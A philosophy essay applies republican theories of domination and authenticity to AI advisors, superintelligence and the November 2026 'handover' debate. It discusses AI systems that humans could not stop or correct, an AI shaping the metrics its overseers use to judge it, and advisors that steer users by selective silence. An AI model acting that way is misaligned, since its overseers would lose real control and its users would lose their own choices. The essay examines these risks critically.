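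Republicans have good reason to want more than this for freedom. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit describe robust legal protection against interference as one of the republican requirements. This protection has to hold even if, for example, an employer turns spiteful. In *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, Alexander Bryan describes the requirement as an absence of exposure to arbitrary power across a range of relevant possible worlds. He thinks this is critical to explaining what is wrong with slavery, but also reports the objection, from Gerald Gaus and others, that it counts barely felt constraints as sources of unfreedom.

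The objection is stronger when the subject is authenticity. Most people's wishes would have been different if a persuasive friend had disliked their plans, or if they had met a certain teacher at nineteen. If an authentic wish must survive every such possibility, hardly any wish is authentic. A defender could restrict the requirement to powers that are lasting and close at hand, which would exclude the teacher nobody met. But that restriction makes sense because such powers are more dangerous and leave a person more dependent, which is no reason to think that they have already influenced what she wants.

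The republican requirement also concerns what people are able to do. It requires that the doors stay open however a person's preferences change, but it doesn't specify which of those preferences would be her own. The image of doors and doorkeepers doesn't fully capture the complaint of a user whose advisor could alter her wishes. Republicans can fairly treat the advisor's power as especially serious without claiming that it has already corrupted her current wishes.

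### Adapting to a known power

Power can change people even if no one uses it, once they know about it. Suppose the user reads that her advisor can change what she wants. She might adjust her wishes to what she imagines it favours, and over a year come to feel that she had never much wanted to live near her sister. Or she might turn down every job it mentioned to prove that it did not run her life. Either way, the advisor's power helps explain what she wants.

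In this version the power affects her, so the manipulator is no longer doing nothing to her. Jonah Goldwater makes a similar point in defence of the liberal view that freedom is simply the absence of interference. He argues that the cases republicans use to show unfreedom without interference actually do involve interference. This is plausible when the person gives something up out of fear, but less so for a slave who does not adapt to his master's power at all, which is the case liberals and republicans disagree about.

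People who know about a power do not always adapt to it. Frankfurt's calmer Jones knew about the threat and would have yielded to it if necessary, but he acted on his earlier decision. Similarly, the user might learn what her advisor can do, worry about it, start keeping a diary of her plans and still want to live near her sister for the old reasons. Her knowledge would then have changed how she deals with the advisor without changing what she wants for herself.

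Frankfurt admits that it would be very hard in practice to know which motive moved Jones. Jones might also have had two motives, each sufficient on its own. A user who knows about the advisor's power may be in this position. She wants to stay near her sister, and she also suspects that the advisor would disapprove of her leaving. If either would have been enough to keep her at home, removing the power would change her reasons but not where she lives. We would then have to ask whether the suspicion actually moved her, not just whether she would have stayed without it.

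None of this applies to the user as first described, because she does not know what the advisor can do. If she found out years later, she would learn that she had been dominated all along, in Pettit's terms, but this would not show that she had adapted to the advisor's power.

### When she cannot tell

Her ignorance suggests a different worry, because she couldn't have told if the advisor had been steering her. She would still remember asking about salary and rent, thinking it over, and concluding that her sister mattered more. She endorses that conclusion, but an advisor that could shape her wishes could presumably shape her endorsement too. It may seem that she can't call a wish her own if she can't tell whether someone else installed it.

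The user certainly has less reason for confidence than she thinks. But whether someone shaped her wish is a fact about the past, and her inability to check it does not change what happened. A painting by Vermeer is still by Vermeer if the documents that would prove it burn. Garnett's account also depends on what happened. He requires that an endorsement not come from earlier subjection, and he points out that the series of checks this involves has to stop somewhere, since nobody can have performed an infinite number of earlier manipulations. In the user's case it stops at once, because the advisor never tried to change her.

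Someone might answer that autonomy depends partly on what a person has good grounds to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn McLeod holds that an autonomous person must trust herself and that this trust must be justified. A person who overestimates her competence fails this requirement even if she feels sure of herself. An advisor's unused power could therefore make a user less autonomous without affecting her mind, if she has no good grounds for trusting her own judgment while the advisor is around.

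Whether the user fails McLeod's test depends on what justifies self-trust. In McLeod's example of overestimation, the person is wrong about herself, whereas the user's judgment is as good as she thinks it is and nobody has interfered with it. A stricter theorist might say that she is right only by luck. Even then, this would count against her autonomy and her entitlement to feel sure, but it wouldn't show that her wishes aren't her own, because a person can doubt a wish that is in fact hers. People who grew up in a strict religious community sometimes spend years wondering whether their modesty is really theirs, and some of them conclude that it was all along.

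Other people may treat the doubt differently. A friend who suspects the advisor steered the user has a reason to ask more questions before helping the user give up the job. But the friend would be looking for evidence that the advisor actually did so, which would be unnecessary if the ability to steer were enough.

### Real options and real abilities

Susan Brison's condition about significant options lets us find fault with a single choice without claiming that anyone influenced it. Frankfurt's Jones fails this condition because Black would have blocked every alternative. The user meets it because she could have taken the job or stayed near her sister, both options mattered to her, and the advisor would not have interfered with either.

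To use Brison's condition against the user, a theorist has to strengthen it so that an option counts only if nobody could take it away at will. That would rule out many options, since the new employer could have withdrawn the offer before she replied, and her landlord could have decided to sell the flat. The theorist might then restrict the condition to powers over how attractive an option seems to her. With this version, the theorist can fault the user's choice without appealing to influence. It is the best available support for the claim that the advisor's unused power reduces her local autonomy.

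Even so, it does not show that the user's wish is inauthentic. The chess-playing prisoner has no good alternatives, but his love of chess is his own. If lacking good options does not make his wish to play inauthentic, having insecure options can hardly make hers so.

Neil Levy's *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* raises a deeper difficulty for anyone who dismisses unused powers. Levy describes an intervener who stands ready to help an agent perform some mental or physical action. Suppose a climber with a weak grip wears a glove that will tighten as soon as her fingers begin to slip. She seems able to climb the cliff even before the glove has done anything. If a device can give a person an ability without acting, Black may also take one away without acting. Levy sees no principled reason to count the helper and ignore Black, so he concludes that we are not entitled to assume that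 Jones keeps the capacities that make him responsible.

If Levy is right about abilities, his argument supports the view that the advisor reduces the user's global autonomy, because it suggests that she no longer has a secure ability to form preferences of her own. But what a person is able to do is different from what she did on a particular day. If the climber reaches the top without slipping, she got there by her own grip alone, even though the glove affected how safe she was and perhaps what she was able to do.

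Levy's point does affect tests of authenticity that ask what a person would conclude if she reflected. Suppose Jones has never thought about his fondness for his home town. Christman's test asks whether he would feel alienated from it if he considered how it arose. If Black would interrupt any reflection that was leading Jones toward alienation, the result would depend on Black's interference rather than Jones's own attitude. The test should instead ask what Jones would conclude if Black left him alone. The user's case does not need this correction, because she did reflect and the advisor did not interfere.

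### Available influence and actual influence

Some invented numbers help show what the unused power does change. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of deciding to take the job if she is left to think it over with the plain facts. The advisor could raise this to 95% by talking about promotion and the pleasures of the new city, or lower it to 10% by bringing up her childhood and her sister's recent illness, but it does neither.

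Its actual influence is the difference between her chance after talking to it and the 60% chance she would have had anyway. Its available influence is the range over which it could have moved her, from 10% to 95%. The table compares this advisor with a much weaker one, which could have moved her only between 58% and 62%.

| Invented case | Chance of taking the job | Actual influence | Available influence |
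|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advisor does not steer | 60% | None | 85 points |
| Strong advisor steers her towards the job | 95% | 35 points up | 85 points |
| Strong advisor steers her against the job | 10% | 50 points down | 85 points |
| Weak advisor does not steer | 60% | None | 4 points |
| Weak advisor steers her towards the job | 62% | 2 points up | 4 points |

The weak advisor that steers her affects her decisions more than the strong one that leaves her alone. This fits Garnett's idea that one person gets another to do something to the extent that his action makes it more likely. The influence available to an advisor measures her position, but only roughly, because, as Pettit notes, domination also varies with how long the power lasts, how easily and safely its holder could use it, and how congenial he would find using it. An advisor that could move her by 85 points once, but would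 be shut down for it, might dominate her less than one that could move her by 20 points every day without penalty.

Even if the advisor did steer her, that would not settle whether a particular decision came from the advisor. If it steered her against the job, her chance of refusing would rise from 40% to 90%. Assuming the steering never turned a refusal into an acceptance, 40 of every 90 refusals would have happened anyway, and the other 50, about 56%, would have happened only because of the steering. If the advisor did not steer her, none of her refusals were due to steering, however much it could have changed her chance of refusing.

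The influence an advisor could use does affect how confident she can be in her decision. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that her advisor steers people against such jobs, and that otherwise it doesn't influence them. Having refused the job, she should think it about 11% likely that she would have accepted it without the steering. With the weak advisor, which could only have lowered her chance of accepting to 58%, the figure is about 0.5%. A stronger advisor therefore gives her more reason for doubt even if it has done nothing. But the 11% is how much she should doubt the decision given what she knows, not the share of it that belongs to the advisor.

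### When silence is a choice

The example assumes that the advisor can refrain from acting, which is less simple for an advisor than for Black. Jones does not know that Black is there, so he draws no conclusions from Black's silence. The user consults her advisor most days, and if it usually warns her about employers in financial trouble, she will take the lack of a warning as a good sign.

Suppose the advisor knows that the new firm is losing money and doesn't tell her. Her chance of accepting is 60%, but it would have been 30% if she had known. The silence may have had little effect compared with having no advisor at all, but it raised her chance of accepting by 30 points compared with the advisor telling her, as she relied on it to do. The second comparison seems right, because the silence affects her through that reliance. Similarly, an accountant who notices a tax bill and says nothing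 has changed his client's situation, because without him she would have checked for herself.

The advisor might also consider steering her and decide not to. This choice does not influence her, because she ends up where she would have been if the advisor had no power to steer. One way to tell restraint from withholding is to imagine a second user whose advisor has the same information and the same habits of warning people, but no ability to steer. The first advisor's silence was restraint if the second user would have heard the same things, and withholding if she would have heard about the firm's losses.

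The problem is harder when the user asks a question, because any answer has to put something first. Suppose she is 70% likely to take the job if the advisor begins with the salary, and 50% likely if it begins with the rents. There may be no neutral order that leaves her at 60%. An advisor that can predict this can't avoid moving her one way or the other.

The advisor can still choose the order for a reason that has nothing to do with the result. If it begins with the salary because she asked about that first, its prediction of what she will decide plays no part in its answer. Her decision then depends partly on an accident of presentation, as it might on fine weather the day she visited the city. People's decisions depend on such accidents all the time and are still their own. If the advisor begins with the salary because it wants her to go, it is acting to bring about her decision, which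 is what Garnett means by getting someone to do something. The words on her screen could be identical in both cases, so she could tell which one she was in only by knowing why the advisor chose that order, and she has no way to find out.

In the original case, the advisor gave her only the salary and the rents. Suppose it also knew that the firm let its staff work from anywhere, and that she counted on it to mention such things. Its silence would then have shaped her decision to refuse, because had she known, she might have had both the job and her sister's company. The wish to live near her sister would still have been her own, since she had it before she asked the advisor.

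## A friendly superintelligence

A user can stop consulting an AI advisor, and its maker can switch it off. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) considers an AI that nobody could stop. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that with luck the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow argues that people should not want to be pets, however kind the owner.

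The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Many who worry about such a machine want to solve the "Friendly AI problem" of ensuring that it continues to care about human interests. Bostrom's best-known example of failure is a machine that is built to make paper clips and uses people as raw material. Sparrow supposes that engineers avoid all such failures and asks what would still be wrong.

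### Why friendliness is not enough

His argument applies Pettit's account of domination to humanity as a whole.

1. A superintelligence could interfere in humanity's choices, and people could not stop it.
2. Whoever has such uncontrolled power over others dominates them, even without using it.
3. Friendliness affects what the AI wants to do and leaves its power as it was.
4. Therefore a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity, and humanity would be unfree.

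Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power would be arbitrary even if it interfered only for people's good, just as a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that its holder must justify his actions and give way if people remain unconvinced.

A superintelligence might ask people what they want and carry out their decision, as a civil service does for a parliament, but people would have no remedy if it stopped, even after a century of following their wishes. Citizens can check a government that stops listening and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow still sees some merit in the proposal, because people can often use AI as a tool for their own ends.

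Other writers want a guarantee that the AI will never turn against humanity. Sparrow replies that such an AI could still harm people if it wanted to, and that this ability is enough for domination.

Sparrow's argument depends on its first premise, which he takes from the people he is criticising. They generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Sparrow says he struggles to form an opinion on whether anyone will build one. His argument doesn't apply to an AI that people could reliably overrule, however clever it was.

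Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, predicting that people would pander to the AI as dogs try to please their owners. He takes the test to show whether people feel dominated, and assumes that their feelings are usually accurate. Read this way, the test is a poor one for a friendly AI, because people who trusted the AI might feel at ease. Pettit himself asks whether people have good reason for fear or deference, which suits Sparrow's argument better.

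### An AI that could not want to harm people

Sparrow concedes that humanity could be free alongside a superintelligence that was unable to act against human interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to. He doubts that this would work, because a machine with such limits on its desires might not count as an agent, or as genuinely intelligent. Even if such limits are possible, engineers probably could not impose them on a superintelligence. Making its motives unchangeable would also make its idea of people's interests unchangeable, so nobody could correct that idea if it were wrong, or became wrong as people changed.

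The concession is hard to reconcile with what he says about guarantees. He objects to an AI that is certain never to turn on people, on the grounds that it could harm them if it wanted to. But an AI that is unable to want to harm people could also harm them if it wanted to. Either this conditional ability to harm is not enough for domination, or the concession is a mistake.

Republicans can defend the concession by recalling why they discount good will. Pettit's reason was that a man who thinks interference is wrong may still come to prefer it. This reason applies to an AI whose friendliness is only very likely to last, but not to one whose motives cannot change. If such an AI is possible, its design protects people in a way that a kind master's character does not.

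But people can be protected from harm without having control. Sparrow refers sometimes to humanity's interests and sometimes to its wishes, and these can conflict. An AI that could never want to harm anyone might still forbid people to smoke or climb mountains, like the friend in Pettit's example who keeps the key to the alcohol cabinet for the drinker's own good. To avoid dominating people, the AI would have to be unable to override their wishes about their own lives.

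It also matters who sets the limits. The drinker controls his friend's power as long as she holds the key on terms that he chose and can change. If people shared in setting an AI's limits and could revise them, the limits would be a form of control over it. If a company fixed the limits permanently, people might be safe but have no say in what the AI did within them. However, a clever AI might persuade people to remove limits that they can revise.

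Engineers could instead restrict what the AI can do, for example by giving it no access to weapons, money or the internet. Unlike good will, this restriction would hold even if the AI's motives turned bad. Whether it would hold against a superintelligence is an engineering question outside the scope of republican theory.

### Whether an AI has a will

Domination requires a will, so a flood cannot dominate anyone. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that automated systems cannot dominate people either, because they have no wills or intentions. They conclude that governments can make citizens freer by letting machines apply the law in place of officials. Their examples include cameras that issue traffic tickets and algorithms that decide on bail or parole.

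They describe a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens had an equal say in adopting that standard and can contest each search, the standard is so vague that courts will often defer to the officer's judgment. Whether he searches someone depends on his will, good or bad. A machine that applies a fixed rule has no moods or grudges, and nobody needs to flatter it.

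The obvious reply is that the machine carries out the will of the people who installed it. Sparks and Jayaram agree in the case of a bank whose algorithm refuses loans on grounds that suit the bankers and that customers can't contest. They claim that automation reduces domination when the people's representatives adopt the system, citizens can challenge its decisions, and it uses only factors that everyone can accept. Even without those conditions, they see some benefit in rules that an official can't change from case to case.

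A second reply is that domination does not require a will. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a gunman in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower both men and women, but only his male victims can count on the law to punish him. She holds that women are dominated by this difference in standing, even if no gunman ever enters the park. If she is right, a system can dominate people too, and replacing officials with machines may leave the domination in place. Sparks and Jayaram respond that automation also helps with equality of standing, because a machine never interprets a rule in bad faith and cannot be anyone's social superior.

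They admit some unease about a machine that sends people to prison. A prisoner can blame or resent a judge, and because the judge is open to that resentment, the prisoner has a small influence over how officials treat him. He can criticise a sentencing program, but it makes no sense to resent it. They add in a footnote that resentment would make sense towards a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will.

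The footnote is only about blame, but it also limits their main argument. They argue that automated systems do not dominate people because such systems lack wills, and this reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that has one. Sparrow's superintelligence has aims, makes plans and acts on them. Republican theorists already hold that a company can dominate people because it makes decisions and carries them out, without requiring proof that it has feelings. By the same standard, a superintelligence could dominate people too.

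People who hope for a friendly AI can't easily argue that it would have no will, because a machine without a will could not care about people. If it were only a very powerful tool, the question would be who controlled the people using it. An ordinary traffic camera, which has no will, and Sparrow's superintelligence, which would have one, are therefore easy cases. An AI advisor is closer to the superintelligence if it can select facts in order to change what its user wants, because it would then be pursuing a goal.

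### When people cannot follow the ruler's reasons

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent system with authority over only one defined matter, such as checking that states comply with treaties. Existing governments would keep all their other powers. Human institutions could suspend or end the system's role, and would have to renew it periodically. Rost assumes the system at least tries to do its job, then tests it against six conditions people normally expect such an authority to meet.

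| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | It fails, and the problem calls for new theory |
| Accountability | It is open, answers for its decisions and can face sanctions | It fails for now, but technical progress may help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Nobody has a solution yet, but technical progress may help |
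| Non-domination | People can effectively contest and direct what it does | It fails, and the problem calls for new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government cannot | It fails, but better institutions may help |
| Resilience | The rest of government can cope if it breaks down | It fails, but better institutions may help |

Rost thinks theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. A patient reader can follow even a judge's two-hundred-page opinion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developer kept the method secret, but people could have understood it if they had seen it. Rost calls this opacity. Incomprehensibility is worse, because people could read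 every step of a superintelligence's reasoning and still not understand it.

The same gap would weaken several safeguards at once. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint a replacement. These checks work separately, so if one fails, another can make up for it. If legislators could not judge the AI's performance at all, they could not assess its explanations, know when to punish it or contest its decisions.

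Rost concludes that the usual republican remedies for domination would not work against a friendly superintelligence. Republicans would normally rewrite an overbearing institution's mandate or replace its officials. Such reforms don't remove power that comes from the gap in ability itself, and a legal right to overrule the AI achieves little if people lack the practical capacity to use it. Rost doubts that Pettit's theory can explain what it would mean to contest a decision in this situation.

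That argument moves too quickly from superior ability to power. A chess program plays far better than its owner, but she can unplug it. Rost is more convincing about people who have a working off switch but can't tell when to use it. Suppose a parliament can suspend the treaty system by a simple vote, and the system would obey. If the members can't tell a sound ruling from a biased one, they have to rely on the system's record, and the AI may be able to influence the figures they use to judge it. The advisor's user has a similar difficulty, since she is free to leave but wouldn't notice a reason to.

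One objection is that Rost's assumptions guarantee his result, because he applies democratic standards to a ruler he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same six conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, largely meet the standard for accountability. This shows that the conditions can be met. But Rost calls the gap between a system and its overseers "radical" when the overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work, and it follows almost immediately that they cannot contest what it does. It remains unclear whether any real system would be that far beyond its overseers in the particular matter they gave it.

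Rost suggests restricting such a system to matters where people can judge the outcome without following the reasoning, much as a patient can tell that her knee still hurts without understanding the surgery. He also suggests having several AIs check one another, but Simpson's example of a slave with three masters shows the limit of this. If the AIs restrain one another but people can't direct any of them, people are safe only as long as enough of the AIs are willing to protect them.

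### What the freedom is worth

Even if Sparrow is right that humanity would be unfree, some people might think the loss is worth accepting. He says the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed", but allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, takes a stricter view. He imagines a benevolent AI that places the whole human race under a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone who cannot manage them. He holds that no reward could make up for people's lost autonomy. In support, he recalls that slave owners in the American South claimed their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

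Douglass shows that the slave owners were wrong about the facts. But if the slaves were miserable, we cannot learn from their case whether a real benefit could ever make up for lost freedom. Suppose a friendly superintelligence would prevent a nuclear war that nothing else could prevent. A person who accepted its rule for that reason would lose something important, but it is hard to believe she would be making a mistake.

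Sparrow's weaker claim is easier to defend, and it still matters because people who list the benefits of superintelligence seldom count the loss of freedom as a drawback. Some of the benefits they list may not require giving up control. A hospital can use an AI-designed drug without giving the AI any power over the hospital. The relevant comparison is between what AI can do under human control and what more it could do without that control. An irreversible handover of control would also bind people born after it.

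### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies argued publicly about such a handover in November 2026. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, described a view said to be common inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it.

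The report connected this view with remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told *The New York Times* in February that where lives or safety depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills noted that Amodei had also expected "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

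Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, *Newsweek*). He called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea", but described his view of letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He thought some uses might need limits, including using AI to build its successors without enough supervision.

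At a *New York Times* conference that month, Altman had used the same phrase, "terrible idea", to describe a gradual handover. Amodei nevertheless accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

Readers disagreed about how far his reply settled the matter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, called the Axios framing uncharitable and found the reply consistent with Amodei's public record, but thought that no AI company had a workable alternative to handing over control. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that one could still reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover.

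The account of opinion inside Anthropic comes from unnamed sources and concerns some of its employees, so it is weak evidence about Amodei's own views. His remark about life-critical cases fits his distinction, since it can refer to tasks such as driving. A passage Mills cites from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, Amodei presented this economy as one possibility and added that the systems might derive their judgments from human values.

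The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but for a republican it matters more whether people can take the job back. A parliament that asks an AI to draft its budget keeps its power if it can reject the draft. If a city lets an AI run its water supply and after twenty years has no engineers who could take over, it may have lost some of its power, even though it seemed to be delegating only a task.

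Democratic approval would not solve this problem, because a majority could vote freely for a ruler that no later majority could remove. That electorate would be like Garnett's soldier, who enlists freely and then has to obey orders, except that its choice would also bind everyone who voted against it. Amodei's appeal to self-determination suggests that he would oppose such a vote. Neither his reply nor the remarks by Altman and Wang explain what would keep a superintelligence under control if it stopped cooperating, which is the question Sparrow's argument raises.

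### Humanity's freedom and one person's wishes

Sparrow writes about humanity's choices, but a group can lose its freedom while its members' desires remain their own. People in a colony do not govern their country, but a farmer there may love his land for his own reasons, and those who want independence really want it. Likewise, if a friendly superintelligence ruled the world, the user of the AI advisor could still want to live near her sister for the same reasons.

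The superintelligence could interfere with each person separately, so on Pettit's view she would be unfree as an individual too. On Oshana's view she would lack global autonomy. Neither conclusion implies that her wish came from the machine. Sparrow's prediction that people would pander to the AI is closer to a claim about preferences, but it would apply only to the wishes of people who adapted to the AI's power.

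People could adapt to a superintelligence before anyone has built it. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, says that many people in the AI industry silently agree that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says they agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He told Teslo that he did not prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence arrived.

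He still wants people to govern themselves, despite his prediction. If he later persuaded himself that he had never much wanted this, he would resemble Elster's fox with the grapes. We would then have reason to doubt that his new preference was authentic, even though no superintelligence yet existed to have power over him.

Collective control does not guarantee individual control either. Suppose voters could switch off every AI in the world by referendum, and no AI could resist. Humanity would have escaped the domination that Sparrow describes, but the advisor's user would have only one vote among billions. Unless the law also let her inspect or challenge her own advisor, the advisor could still change what she wanted, and she would be unable to stop it.

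## An AI advisor built around one person's values

An AI advisor might lead a person away from her own values, and one remedy is to build it around those values. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, suggest training a language model on what a person has written, so that it could describe her changing values and help her reflect on who she wants to be. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes in more detail how such a "personalized AI advisor" might work.

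Lang compares this personal advisor with generic ones that come with a fixed creed, such as Father Justin, a chatbot that gives Catholic advice. People have little reason to choose a Calvinist or utilitarian advisor unless they already half believe the creed. A user who asks one about care for a dying parent will get general principles that miss what matters in her family. A generic advisor also can't learn, so a user who starts to doubt the creed will only hear the creed defended. Lang's advisor would give a user the advice it predicts she would give herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be, and it would never tell her what is right.

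### The Anchoring Problem

The advisor would first gather information about the user through interviews, questionnaires and perhaps her online behaviour. It would then build two models, one of the user as she is and one of her "aspirational self", the person she wants to become. When she asked for advice, it would give whatever answer seemed most likely to narrow the gap between the two.

In Lang's example, a generous host offers the user a meat dish. She is a lapsed vegetarian, and her aspirational self doesn't eat meat. The advisor reminds her of this, and she replies that the person it describes isn't her. There are three possible explanations:

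- The advisor misunderstood her from the start.
- It understood her, but her values have since changed.
- She still holds the value, finds it hard to live by, and disowns it to excuse herself.

Saying she "never" cared about vegetarianism suggests the first explanation, and saying she "no longer" cares suggests the second, but someone making excuses could say either. Lang's "Anchoring Problem" is the difficulty of deciding which self should guide the advice. An advisor that "drops anchor" keeps to the values the user started with, and may hold her to an ideal she has outgrown. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she now says about herself, and may indulge passing moods.

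Lang's advisor always works towards the aspiring self, so the present self and the aspiring one compete less than they first appear to. But the advisor has to decide whether to rely on the description the user gave last year or the one she gives today.

Lang borrows part of his answer from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who thinks that a person who acts against her better judgment has two points of view that she can't weigh against each other. For example, the taste of meat is a reason to eat it from her subordinate point of view, but not from the dominant one, which she endorses when she deliberates. Lang would have the advisor support the dominant view by default, but not always. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, a runaway slave, and feels guilty about lying to the slave hunters to protect him. An advisor that always supported the dominant view would have urged Huck to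 turn Jim in.

### Co-reasoning

Lang proposes that the advisor and the user settle such questions together, in a continuing conversation he calls co-reasoning. The advisor contributes its record of the user's behaviour and its skill at finding patterns, while she contributes introspection and her experience of a life the advisor can't observe. Each must give reasons to the other.

He sketches a few rules for these conversations. A value the user held last month should still count this month unless something has changed. If she says it has changed, she should be able to explain why the advisor ought to believe her, but she does not have to defend the new value. A sudden, major and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one. The advisor might ask what she felt when it gave the unwelcome advice, or whether she has lived up to other demanding ideals. If she feels she betrayed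 herself, that suggests weakness of will, but if she feels estranged from the old ideal, that suggests a real change. When the evidence is unclear, the advisor leaves its models as they are.

People may welcome an advisor that disagrees with them in this way. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants who read advice on dilemmas favoured an advisor that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from theirs. That is encouraging for Lang, but it also suggests that an advisor could steer people more effectively by arguing from their values.

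Like Westlund, Lang expects people to answer for their commitments, but his advisor also judges whether the answer is good enough. Suppose the user who turned down the job tells her advisor next spring that she would like to live somewhere else after all. The advisor asks whether she has quarrelled with her sister. The question is useful, but if the advisor judges her answers inadequate, it will go on advising her as if she wanted to stay. Lang stresses that the advisor can't veto her decisions or coerce her, and she is free to ignore it. Even so, its daily advice would favour a wish she says she has given up.

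Pettit's drinker gets his key back after the agreed notice, whether or not his friend thinks he is being weak. If he first had to convince her that he had really changed his mind, she would have much more power over him. An advisor could also require only notice, stating its doubts but accepting the user's new description of herself if she repeated it a week later.

Lang has an argument against letting users personalize the rules for accepting changes. If an advisor used its theory of value change to approve a revision of that same theory, it would undermine its authority to approve the revision. A fixed delay avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any theory of how values change. *Self++* (2026), a design for AI in virtual and augmented reality, comes closer to giving users this kind of control. They can edit the advisor's goals and the weight given to each, decline a line of reasoning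 and override its defaults. These powers improve a user's standing because she can use them without the advisor's agreement. They would help her less against steering she didn't notice.

Lang recognises that an advisor may shape the values it is supposed to describe, and calls this the Interference Problem. People often give machines too much authority, so if the advisor wrongly tells the user that she cares more about family than work, she may believe it and gradually make it true. He recommends that the advisor exert little influence by default, for example by keeping to text and stating facts in the least biasing way it can. He also rules out a "dictatorial" advisor that disregards the user's own perspective, even if she asks for one, and compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that nobody can coherently choose to be a slave.

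These rules govern the advisor's conduct, and an advisor that followed them would be much less likely to lead a user to form wishes that weren't authentically her own. But it could still have the power to do so, and she might not notice if it stopped following the rules.

### Queloz and the liberalism of fear

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz replied to Lang in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025). He starts from the political theorist Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", the view that a liberal society should put preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good. Lang concentrates on the good of helping people become who they want to be. Queloz thinks Lang neglects the evil of someone using the advisors to manipulate people who have much less power.

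Co-reasoning gives the user and the advisor equal roles, since each has to justify itself to the other, but Queloz argues that it does not give them equal power. When they disagree about what the user values, the advisor can tell her that she felt differently "on these 132 prior occasions" and that her present view is an outlier. The advisor may be wrong, but she may find it hard to resist because she can't match its memory or analysis.

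A similar system, Mind Mapper, already exists. According to MIT Media Lab, it listens to people through a smartwatch for six to twelve days and reports patterns in their behaviour. One pattern was "When faced with conflict, I tend to withdraw rather than speak up". Participants rated the patterns as accurate (86%) and uniquely personal. These ratings are limited evidence that the patterns were true, because people who defer to a machine about themselves would rate even false patterns as accurate. But they do show that people can find such descriptions convincing after less than two weeks of recording.

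Queloz also argues that personalisation can stabilise domination by turning an injustice into a personal challenge. Suppose one of the hotel maids in Oshana's discussion tells her advisor that she dreads her manager. The advisor might teach her to stay calm, even though the problem is that he can sack her whenever he likes. Hill's deferential wife aspires to be a perfect wife, so an advisor that followed her values would help her anticipate what her husband wants.

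He proposes three political constraints on personalized advisors:

1. Non-domination has priority over helping people fulfil their aspirations.
2. The public must be able to contest the norms by which the advisors operate.
3. Advisors must recognise that citizens carry some burdens that can't be turned into personal projects.

The first two are directly about power. But public contestation would let the user challenge her own advisor only if the public adopted a rule allowing it.

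### Lang's answer

In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) first replies that his advisor would have a "single intake valve", meaning that once paired with a user, it would accept information only from her. She could still learn from anyone, but a company or government could not feed the advisor instructions. Outsiders could influence it only through the basic commitments its designers gave it, such as its logic, its standards of evidence and its theory of how values change. Lang suggests that designers might disclose even these commitments, so that his own version could be advertised as "Callardian".

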